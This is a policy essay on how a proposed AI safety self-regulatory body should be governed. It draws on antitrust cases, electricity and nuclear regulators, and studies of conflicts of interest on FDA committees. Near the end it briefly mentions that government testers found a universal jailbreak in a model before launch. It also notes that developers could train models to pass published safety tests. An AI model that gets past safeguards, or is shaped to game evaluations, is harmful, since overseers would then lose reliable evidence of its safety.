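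A board of company representatives does limited harm in a forum that mainly funds research and shares information, because it rarely makes decisions against a particular firm. But SAFA would decide whose auditors qualify and perhaps which models need testing. If it copied the Forum's board, employees of three rivals would make those decisions.

The Forum's history also weakens the claim that companies can move quickly once they have a body of their own. Three years after the Forum was founded, the developers still had no common rules for incident reports or auditors. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations to answer public concern, and doubted that another would solve the problem.

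### The White House accord and Meta's objection

The White House accord of September 29 creates no shared body. On December 3 officials met its six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced the dates for hiring auditors and holding the first board reviews. By the end of December each company is also to publish a timetable for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

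"Independent" means something different here than it does in an SRO. An independent company director has no significant tie to that company's management but still owes a duty to the company and its shareholders. Google's committee could question Google's executives, but it could not inspect OpenAI's models or set a standard for Anthropic. The six committees could therefore each apply a different standard. SAFA could make the audits easier to compare by certifying the auditors, but the companies are due to hire their auditors before SAFA is likely to exist.

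Meta accepts the accord but rejects a joint body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke in support of the accord's several layers of audits and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new AI regulation, and 李 says the White House's draft order stalled because of their opposition. According to ETV Bharat, Meta argues that no single organization, public or private, should govern AI safety and that each company should be responsible for its own products.

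This argument has some merit. Under separate systems, a mistake in one company's tests doesn't carry over to the others, and no company has to obey rules that its rivals wrote. Meta also has a commercial reason to resist a standard drafted by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But individual responsibility does little about the competitive pressure that the founders describe. Felstead calls this a "race to the bottom", in which a company that spends longer on safety loses ground to others that don't. A common standard would ease that pressure among the companies that signed up to it, but with Meta outside, SAFA's members would still have at least one large competitor free to move faster.

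### Rivals setting each other's terms

Like Meta, the Canadian AI company Cohere is wary of the founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

This complaint has a basis in American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had any benefits. They usually judge joint technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Gavoor calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine" for private governance of AI. Felstead worries that even a groundless fear of prosecution could discourage developers from useful joint work.

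On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of unlawfully agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint cites Amodei's remark that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The suit challenges the alleged slowdown rather than SAFA, but the complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that the companies had been working together for weeks.

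### ASME v. Hydrolevel (1982)

An older case shows how one company can use a safety standard against a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, writes technical codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, began selling one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, and in 1971 it won an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

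A subcommittee of volunteers, many of them from industry, interpreted that part of the code. Its vice chairman, John James, was a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, and its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a company that insured boilers. James and colleagues met Hardin and planned a letter, which both men helped write, asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. ASME's staff sent the letter to Hardin, as subcommittee chairman, for an answer, and the society's procedures let him reply without consulting the other members. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, warned that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

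By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He formally recused himself while the subcommittee considered the complaint and confirmed the original answer, but he later helped draft the letter announcing the result.

Hydrolevel sued. The two companies whose executives had arranged the letter settled, but ASME went to trial and lost. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld its liability by six votes to three, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme and its leaders had not approved it. The officials had acted with the society's apparent authority, and customers believed the letter because it came from ASME. The Court reasoned that a standards body that risks paying damages has a reason to police its own volunteers.

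SAFA would face the same danger in its technical committees. Suppose an engineer from one of the founders sat on a committee that decided which testing methods count, and the committee rejected a method used only by a startup. SAFA itself could owe triple damages if a court found that the engineer had used the committee to exclude a competitor. A board with an independent majority might never hear of the decision. To prevent this, SAFA would need conflict rules for committee members and drafters as well as board members.

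### North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015)

The second case concerns an official state regulator, North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members were practicing dentists elected by the state's other dentists, and one was a hygienist elected by hygienists. The governor appointed the eighth, a consumer representative. Dentists, including eight of the ten who served on the board during the dispute, had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth since the 1990s. Around 2003, people without dental licenses began offering the service at lower prices in places such as salons and mall kiosks.

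Dentists complained to the board about unlicensed teeth whiteners, mostly over their prices and seldom over harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and in many of them it warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. It also urged mall operators to consider expelling whitening kiosks. The state's dental statute did not mention teeth whitening, and the board had not asked a court or any other state official to decide whether the statute covered it. Unlicensed providers nevertheless left the market.

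The FTC charged the board with unfair competition. The board replied that, as an arm of the state, it was immune from antitrust law. In February 2015 the Supreme Court rejected this defense, six to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the market itself. The mere possibility of supervision isn't enough. Hovenkamp predicted in *Antitrust, Capture, Federalism and the North Carolina Dental Case* that the ruling would reopen an old dispute about how far federal antitrust law should defer to the states.

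That immunity protects state policy, so SAFA, a private body with no state mandate, could not claim it even with a supervisor. Federal law has a similar principle for SROs. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed exchanges to fix their members' commission rates because the SEC had the power to review them and had actively used it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), by contrast, the exchange lost after ordering its members to cut their wire connections to brokers outside the exchange, a decision the SEC had no power to review. Government supervision therefore gives an SRO legal protection as well as a check on its members, and the developers give up both by founding SAFA without a supervisor.

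### What exemption SAFA might need

The founders disagree about whether they need special permission. Amodei asked for government mediation and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the three companies can work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

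Current and former antitrust officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. His Biden-era predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that real safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

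This skepticism partly helps SAFA's defenders, because if the law already permits safety cooperation, SAFA may need no exemption for most of its work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens sharing security flaws, incident reports and defensive techniques to the cybersecurity cooperation that federal agencies approved in a 2014 policy statement. It treats agreements on release dates, capabilities or the pace of development as closer to limits on output. Most of SAFA's reported tasks fall into the first, legally safer group. A compulsory test before release would be harder to classify, since a failed test delays a product.

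Guidance from the agencies could settle some of these doubts. The Justice Department can review a proposed plan and say in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the current head of its Antitrust Division, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One thought a standards organization could work under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance only tells companies what the agencies will do, though, and customers and excluded rivals can still sue.

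A 2004 federal statute gives standards bodies more antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its work generally owes actual rather than triple damages if it loses. To qualify, a body must write voluntary consensus standards through an open process that balances different interests and allows appeals. The statute does not protect participating companies, which is one reason Holland & Knight describes the existing safe harbors as partial. A SAFA run by three developers would have trouble showing a balance of interests. Seats for smaller developers, business customers and independent experts would strengthen its claim.

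A safety purpose alone would not justify a restrictive rule under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. SAFA would therefore have to show that a standard helped competition, for example by letting customers compare products they could not easily test themselves.

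Penalties would carry the greatest legal risk. Gavoor suggests that a private body can enforce its rules through membership, certification and market access. If large customers or federal agencies refused to buy models without a SAFA certificate, the founders would have a strong reason to comply to keep theirs. But they could also use certification to shut out a competitor, who could sue much as Hydrolevel did. SAFA could reduce that risk by having people with no tie to any developer make certification decisions and letting rejected companies appeal to an outside panel. Neither step requires a law, but the founders would have to give up control over decisions about their own models.

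## The case for keeping developers off the board

Critics of self-regulation do not want to rely on developers to give up control over decisions about their own models. One argument against giving developers votes is that even a minority of seats could let them block a rule. Thomas's board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. Suppose it has seven independents and five people from developers, and it is voting on whether to adopt a costly test for dangerous biological knowledge. If the five vote together against the test, it passes only if all seven independents support it. If one independent votes no, the result is a 6–6 tie. Without the five, four votes out of seven would be enough. Developers won't always vote together, but they all gain from weak or late rules, and their seats would matter most in votes where they share that interest.

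Recusal can't solve this conflict of interest because it covers only individual cases. A vote on a general rule is close to a vote on a named company when everyone on the board knows whose next model would fail the test. Directors from developers might also learn about their rivals' unreleased models from the board's papers.

Another argument is that even completely unbiased developers have no special right to accept risk on the public's behalf, though their engineers can estimate it. Sam Altman said in an interview that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Setting the pass mark on a safety test is the same kind of choice, since it determines how much risk people outside the company must bear.

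The critics disagree about who should decide instead.

### A narrow job for a private body

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official who would give an SRO only a narrow role, worries about locking in arrangements that benefit a few established companies and their investors but harm the public. The makeup of the board matters less if the private body's role is narrow enough. For example, developers could help run a body that maintains testing software while a public authority decides which models may be released. These roles would be hard to keep separate, though, because choosing what to measure can determine which models pass.

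Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, opposes any outsourcing of regulation to the companies. In *Slippery slop*, she points to Meta, which began overseeing its own conduct through new internal initiatives around 2018. She thinks the company meant them mainly to hold off government scrutiny, and says jury trials have since revealed that Meta concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This is good evidence against trusting a company's private promises, but weaker evidence against an industry body with outsiders on its board, because Meta's initiatives were internal to one company. Khan wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, breaking up the AI giants and "truly independent supervision".

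Ramzanali and Lenhart would give their new expert agency a wider remit than safety testing, including competition and data protection, because, they argue, AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. A board concerned only with frontier models would have no power over most of those businesses.

All of these plans need Congress to act, and any new agency would answer to a president who can dismiss its head.

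### An independent standard-setter instead of an agency

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, treats that presidential control as a reason not to create an agency at all. He argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that developers already have in place much of what a regulator would demand. They publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would stop a launch, and documents listing each model's weaknesses. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies can't provide an outsider's check that they followed their own procedures. Gadinis therefore wants an independently set written standard and auditors who verify that each developer has met it.

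Accounting offers a model for a board without developers. In 1973 professional accounting bodies founded a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

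This is the clearest precedent for removing an industry from the board while keeping the body private. It also shows how much such a body depends on governments, since the SEC pressed for reform and national laws require companies to use the standards. No American agency now has similar leverage over AI developers. Auditors also need oversight because the companies they check pay them, and in 2002 Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a separate regulator.

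Companies that lose their votes can also apply pressure from outside the board. In the early 1990s, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, planned to make companies count stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop it. The board gave way and did not require the expense until 2004, after a wave of accounting scandals. An AI board without developers could face similar pressure the first time it delayed an important model. Even so, the companies had to make their case in public, where opponents could answer it.

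### Seats for the public and for smaller firms

Austin wants any AI body to be representative, transparent and accountable, and thinks SAFA fails because it has no equivalent of the SEC behind it. Federal officials don't reassure Austin either. The White House accord approved regular safety meetings among the companies, and the next morning the FTC disclosed an investigation into several of those companies. The government could so approve the cooperation it liked and threaten the rest. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll shows support for independent standards in general, but a board can't use it to decide how strict a particular test should be.

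One or two public seats wouldn't settle that either, because no two people can represent the whole public. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes other ways to gather public opinion, including citizen assemblies such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI. An assembly could consider how much risk is acceptable and tell the board its answer before the board sets a pass mark.

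Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) offers a way to decide where industry control is tolerable. Companies usually run the process for technical standards, such as how AI systems connect to other software, but the article says standards for how companies behave should involve civil society, with governments overseeing the process and enforcing the result. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. A pre-launch safety standard falls into both categories, because the test method is largely technical but the decision to withhold a model that fails is a matter of conduct.

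Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects mainly to the small number of companies involved. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez recalls that in 1975 the SEC recognized three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds. The SEC later recognized a few more firms, but they disappeared through mergers, and twenty-five years later there were again only three. These firms later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Gomez also cites European car manufacturers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that complex, safety-critical vehicles required control over who sold and repaired them.

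The rating firms held no seats on a regulator's board, so their history bears more on payment and barriers to entry than on voting. It is a good warning about SAFA's plan to certify auditors, since a short list of approved auditors could become permanent. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, which explains Gomez's emphasis on smaller rivals but doesn't make him wrong. Giving those rivals seats would help against rules that favor the largest companies, but it would also add voters who gain from a weak test. Gomez seems to want developers to have a role short of voting. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he expects solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

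### How the electricity industry votes without sitting on the board

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) comes close to what these critics want. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress replaced voluntary reliability rules with compulsory ones. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them. NERC's board has about ten independent trustees plus its president. Trustees may not work for the companies they regulate, although former utility executives have served.

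A separate Member Representatives Committee represents the industry through 12 sectors, most with two representatives each. Private utilities, city-owned utilities, power generators, large customers, small customers and governments all have their own sectors. The committee elects the trustees, votes on bylaw changes and advises on budgets and plans, but it has no vote when the trustees adopt a standard.

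Companies do vote earlier, on the draft. Anyone with a material interest can register to vote in one of ten segments, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. A segment with hundreds of voters counts for no more than a segment with ten, so the largest group can't outvote the others through numbers alone.

In April 2013, gunmen shot at an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The following year, NERC wrote a physical security standard requiring companies to identify their most critical substations, have someone else check the list, and protect the sites on it.

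| Stage | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Order | FERC, which has five seats | On March 7, 2014, gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard |
| Drafting | A drafting team under a 22-seat Standards Committee: two members from each segment, a chair and a vice chair | Wrote the text, with shortened periods for comment |
| Ballot | Registered voters in ten segments | Approved the draft with more than 80 percent of the weighted vote |
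| Adoption | The independent trustees and the president | Adopted the standard on May 13 |
| Federal approval | FERC | Approved it on November 20 and ordered a change |

The change concerned one word in the draft, which covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC thought the undefined term might let companies leave out critical sites. The federal supervisor caught this loophole after the industry had voted for the wording and the independent trustees had adopted it. The process took less than nine months, which is quick for a compulsory rule but slow compared with an AI company's release schedule.

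The ballot is the weak point of this model because an industry can use it to block a rule before the trustees see it. In 2010 FERC objected that companies could vote down standards the commission had ordered. NERC then adopted a procedure that lets trustees call a new ballot with a lower threshold and, as a last resort, submit a standard without the industry's approval. The trustees first used it in August 2024, after companies rejected drafts on how solar farms, wind farms and batteries should keep operating through grid disturbances. A revised draft then passed. The trustees may have gone so long without using the procedure because the threat of it worked, or because they disliked confronting the industry.

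An AI body could weaken the veto by grouping voters into equally weighted segments. If frontier developers were one of six segments, alongside groups such as customers, smaller developers and security researchers, they couldn't block a draft alone.

### Can outsiders judge a frontier model?

The main objection to excluding developers is that outsiders don't know enough to regulate them. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* says bluntly that there is "no one in government that can or should try to figure that out". Gruver (2026), in *FDR’s lesson for AI regulation*, argues more mildly that self-regulatory organizations work because they draw on their members' knowledge of the business.

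Nuclear power provides better evidence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. An adviser to the institute, writing in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026), credits it with making the industry safer and improving its economic performance. The adviser argues that the system worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that a review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing".

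But the institute's experts inspect and advise, while a federal agency sets binding rules and imposes penalties. The nuclear example therefore supports using the industry's experts but is weak evidence for giving their employers a vote. Critics argue that AI developers can likewise lend engineers to the committees that design tests and explain the results, while people with no stake in the outcome decide what to require. NERC's drafting teams already work in much this way.

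Outsiders can also find serious problems when they have access. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four laboratories. In both cases the developers chose to grant access, so lack of access may limit outsiders more than lack of knowledge does.

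Borrowing experts is also difficult. The Los Angeles Times adviser doubts that many companies will part with key employees or risk losing trade secrets, and suggests hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, says in a podcast that competent auditors are scarce because the laboratories hire them and then ask why there are none. In the same discussion, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn that developers can train a model to pass a published test, or test it privately and submit it only once they know it will pass. A borrowed engineer who had written the test questions could make that easier.

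Letting developers advise the board but not vote also has a limit. If a committee of developers' employees tells the board that only one test is practical, the board's independence does little good. Hydrolevel lost customers because of a letter from a technical subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, without any vote by the society's leaders. An AI body would need some expert staff of its own who could rerun a test and propose another. It could let engineers borrowed from developers work on methods without showing them the final test questions, and publish any disagreement among the experts. A board without developers might still misjudge what a test costs or demand one that nobody can run. Public comment and an appeal would give developers a chance to correct such mistakes.

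### The Council on Foreign Relations' conditions

The three former officials and fellows who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations care less about the number of board seats than about who controls the work done under the board. They would split that work into three jobs. The first, defining "safe", would have outside funding. For the second, developers would pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons, and could lend it technical staff. For the third, organizations with a record of public-interest work, such as the research institute RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, would evaluate the models. The article doesn't identify a source for the outside funding, which is the hardest part of the plan to supply.

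Several other conditions deal with access and staffing:

- Developers would commit money for several years and access to their models in the same agreement, including models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.
- A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. Rules for what to publish, what to tell only the developer and what to classify would exist from the first day.
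- Evaluators would have stable careers, with conflict rules meant to keep the job from becoming a route into a frontier company.
- Early on, the body would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date, and would say openly that its findings were provisional.

They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organizations, and protect money for assessing effects on privacy and other rights. They don't say whether developers could also have seats. Kat Duffy, one of the three, said in the podcast that a member who represents a state that depends heavily on one industry may want the same things as that industry, which is a reason not to rely on the number of public seats.

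## Do independent seats change what a board decides?

Supporters of a mixed board and critics who want developers off it agree that a board's membership affects its decisions. No AI body has a record that could test this, so the evidence comes from older institutions: the state boards that license American doctors and hairdressers, the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, and the groups that write accounting rules and internet standards. Researchers have compared how often these bodies punish people, how hard they make it to enter a trade, how their members vote and how long they take to agree. Most effects they found are small or uncertain. The largest concerns members' financial ties to a company, not the number of seats set aside for outsiders.

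### How few boards outsiders control

State licensing boards decide who may work as a doctor, dentist or barber, and together they control entry to the jobs of almost 30 percent of American workers. Many reserve seats for "public members" from outside the profession, who correspond to the independent members of an AI board. For *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) read the statutes behind all 1,790 boards. The law requires 1,515 of them (85 percent) to have a majority of members who currently practice the occupation they regulate. About 78 percent of all the boards have explicit power to write rules.

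Practitioners have even more control than these figures suggest. Allensworth counted the seats that statutes require, but also found public seats that stayed vacant for long periods, public members who didn't attend, and rules that barred public members from voting. The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* adds that boards can meet with only industry members present and that many states let a practitioner's spouse hold a public seat. Cato wants to abolish most occupational licenses, but its count of practitioner majorities matches Allensworth's.

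This makes the effect of independent seats hard to measure. A researcher who counts the public seats in a statute will include empty ones, and so will tend to underestimate the effect of a member who attends and votes. Few boards have a public majority, so most comparisons are between boards with a few public members and boards with fewer. Thomas's AI board, where independents outnumber the other members by two or three, falls outside the range that most of these data cover.

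### Disciplining doctors

Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested which characteristics of state medical boards went with more frequent discipline of doctors from 1993 to 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff or were more independent of state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight and political control over a board's budget made no detectable difference.

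Staffing probably matters because the board sees a case only after someone has investigated it. If a board receives 500 complaints a year and employs two investigators, its public members will vote only on the few dozen cases the investigators finish. Adding a third investigator may lead to more penalties than adding a third public member. The same could be true of an AI body whose staff have time to check only some of the models developers submit.

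The study counted penalties, which doesn't show whether a board punished the right doctors, and a board may discipline more often because its state has more bad doctors. Public members might also influence something other than the number of penalties, such as their severity. The study found no detectable effect, but public members were nearly always a minority on the boards, so it provides little evidence about what a majority would do.

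Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, used Law and Hansen's data and found that medical boards disciplined more doctors as their state legislatures became more liberal. If boards respond to politics, though they are supposed to be apolitical, then a state's politics can affect both the number of public seats and the number of penalties. A simple comparison between states could then mistake the effect of politics for the effect of public seats.

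An earlier article, *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), examined legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts without using statistics. It similarly concluded that adding citizen members might make the public more willing to accept the boards but could be a cosmetic change.

### Rules for entering a trade

Members of a licensing board, such as one for hairdressers, usually gain from strict entry rules because new entrants compete with existing practitioners. If public members counteract that interest, boards with more of them should require less training.

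Cosmetology fits this prediction loosely. *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020), from Arizona State University's Center for the Study of Economic Liberty, found that training took 50 more calendar days than the national average in the eight states where the industry controlled the board most strongly. The Goldwater Institute, which campaigns against licensing rules, compared the two ends of the scale and found that training averaged about 340 days in the states where license holders and people connected to cosmetology schools had the least control over the board, and 435 days where they had complete control. The schools have a financial interest because they sell the training.

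These are raw averages, and CSEL calls its evidence preliminary. The main problem is that a state's licensing law often fixes the hours of training. Where the legislature chose both the hours and the board's membership, a strong trade association could have obtained long training and a friendly board in the same session, and the board would not have caused the extra days of training. Cato reports that the best predictor of whether a state licensed an occupation was whether the occupation already had a trade association there.

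CSEL lists Arizona, with Arkansas and California, among the rare states with a public majority on the cosmetology board. But Arizona created that majority only in 2020, the year of the index, so any training rule in force at the time predated the reform. Arizona would be more useful in a later study that compared its rules before and after the change.

Economists and political scientists have studied this question for decades, using different measures. *Public Members on Occupational Licensing Boards* (Graddy and Nichol, 1989) examines the regulatory reforms that legislatures pass, and *Public Members on Medical Licensing Boards and the Choice of Entry Barriers* (Broscheid and Teske, 2003) examines the entry barriers that medical boards choose. Legislative reforms are hard to attribute to public members because the political shift that put them on a board may also have produced the reforms.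 A medical board can make an exam easier while requiring more years of training, so a researcher who tracks only exam results may credit public members with a change that the longer training cancels out.

### Votes on new drugs

Drug approval is a closer parallel to pre-launch standards for AI. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the agency sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on the evidence first. The committee includes an industry representative who has no vote, but the experts who do vote often consult for drug companies, receive research grants from them or own shares in them.

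Unlike most licensing boards, these committees let researchers compare the votes of members with and without ties on the same question, about the same drug, on the same day. Differences between drugs or states therefore can't explain a difference between the two groups' votes.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004, 76 of which had usable votes. The researchers were from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. Members with a tie to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to support it, though a competitor would presumably have preferred the drug to fail.

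To check the competitor result, Lurie and colleagues simulated the votes of members with ties 100,000 times. In each run, the chance that such a member voted yes was the share of members without ties who voted yes at the same meeting. If ties made no difference, members with a tie to a competitor would have cast about 29 or 30 favorable votes in all. They cast 36, slightly more than chance would easily explain.

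Ties to the drug's own manufacturer showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison, because at many others the vote was unanimous or nobody had such a tie. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might screen out the worst conflicts with manufacturers, or that people with ties to any drug company might be friendlier to the industry in general.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The larger sample allowed the study to separate members with ties only to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes favorably with the odds for a member without ties. The table's last column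 converts them into percentages for a question on which members without ties split evenly.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16, could be chance | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The large figure for advisory boards may reflect loyalty as well as income, because a company's advisory board meets repeatedly and asks its members to help the company succeed. Companies may also invite people who already like their products, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, published in The Milbank Quarterly, found that members who received speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to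 support the sponsor. Earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned in 2009, had found no significant link between ties and votes.

### Does removing people with ties improve the decision?

Experts with financial ties may also know more. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara estimated each committee member's skill and bias separately, using data such as publications, research grants and payments from industry. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled. In the model, removing the ties had only a small effect on how members voted.

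Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, went further in defending members with ties. They found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition had a consistent but weak tendency to vote for approval, while members with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to do so. Their earlier draft, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also studied what happened after an act of Congress in effect excluded members with financial conflicts. The average expertise of the committees fell sharply, and approval votes rose. If members with ties had been pushing drugs through, the exclusion should have reduced approval votes.

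The before-and-after comparison is suggestive, but the drugs that came before the committees may also have changed. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a related but weaker claim, Cooper and Golec's finding that committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's later decisions. But the FDA reads the committee's vote before it decides. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that from 2010 to 2021 the agency followed its advisers in most cases and leaned toward approval when it didn't. A committee that favors the industry would therefore tend to agree with the agency even when both were wrong.

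Newer work hasn't settled the dispute. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for nonvoting speakers at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony.

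Together, the drug studies make it likely that a close tie to one company sways votes on that company's product. They give little support to the idea that every industry tie corrupts every vote. An industry member of an AI board would have one of the riskier ties, since a developer's employee depends on a single company for a salary and usually for shares. None of the FDA's voting experts who received consulting fees was in quite that position.

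### Recusal

These findings favor recusal when a board decides about one company. If Google appealed a failed safety test to an AI board, a member employed by Google should not vote. The case for excluding someone with modest contracts at several developers is weaker, because Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to both a company and its competitors. Relias Media quotes her warning that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

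The result doesn't carry over to votes on a general rule. A drug committee's decision can help a sponsor at its rivals' expense, so a member's income from a rival can offset the influence of income from the sponsor. When a board votes on a new test for every developer, the developers' interests coincide, so each additional contract an expert has with a developer strengthens the incentive to vote no.

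Recusal also changes fewer outcomes than one might expect. Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without members who had conflicts. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at eight and no different at four, but no majority switched sides. Even the shift in margins is partly arithmetic, since removing members from a committee that mostly votes yes will usually shrink the margin.

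Independent seats can change the outcome of a close vote. In February 2005, an FDA committee voted on whether three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, should stay on the market despite their heart risks. Of the votes cast by members who had received consulting fees from the makers, 93 percent favored the drugs, compared with 56 percent of the other members' votes. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The meeting fell just outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, and the FDA had classed it as a general discussion rather than a decision on one product.

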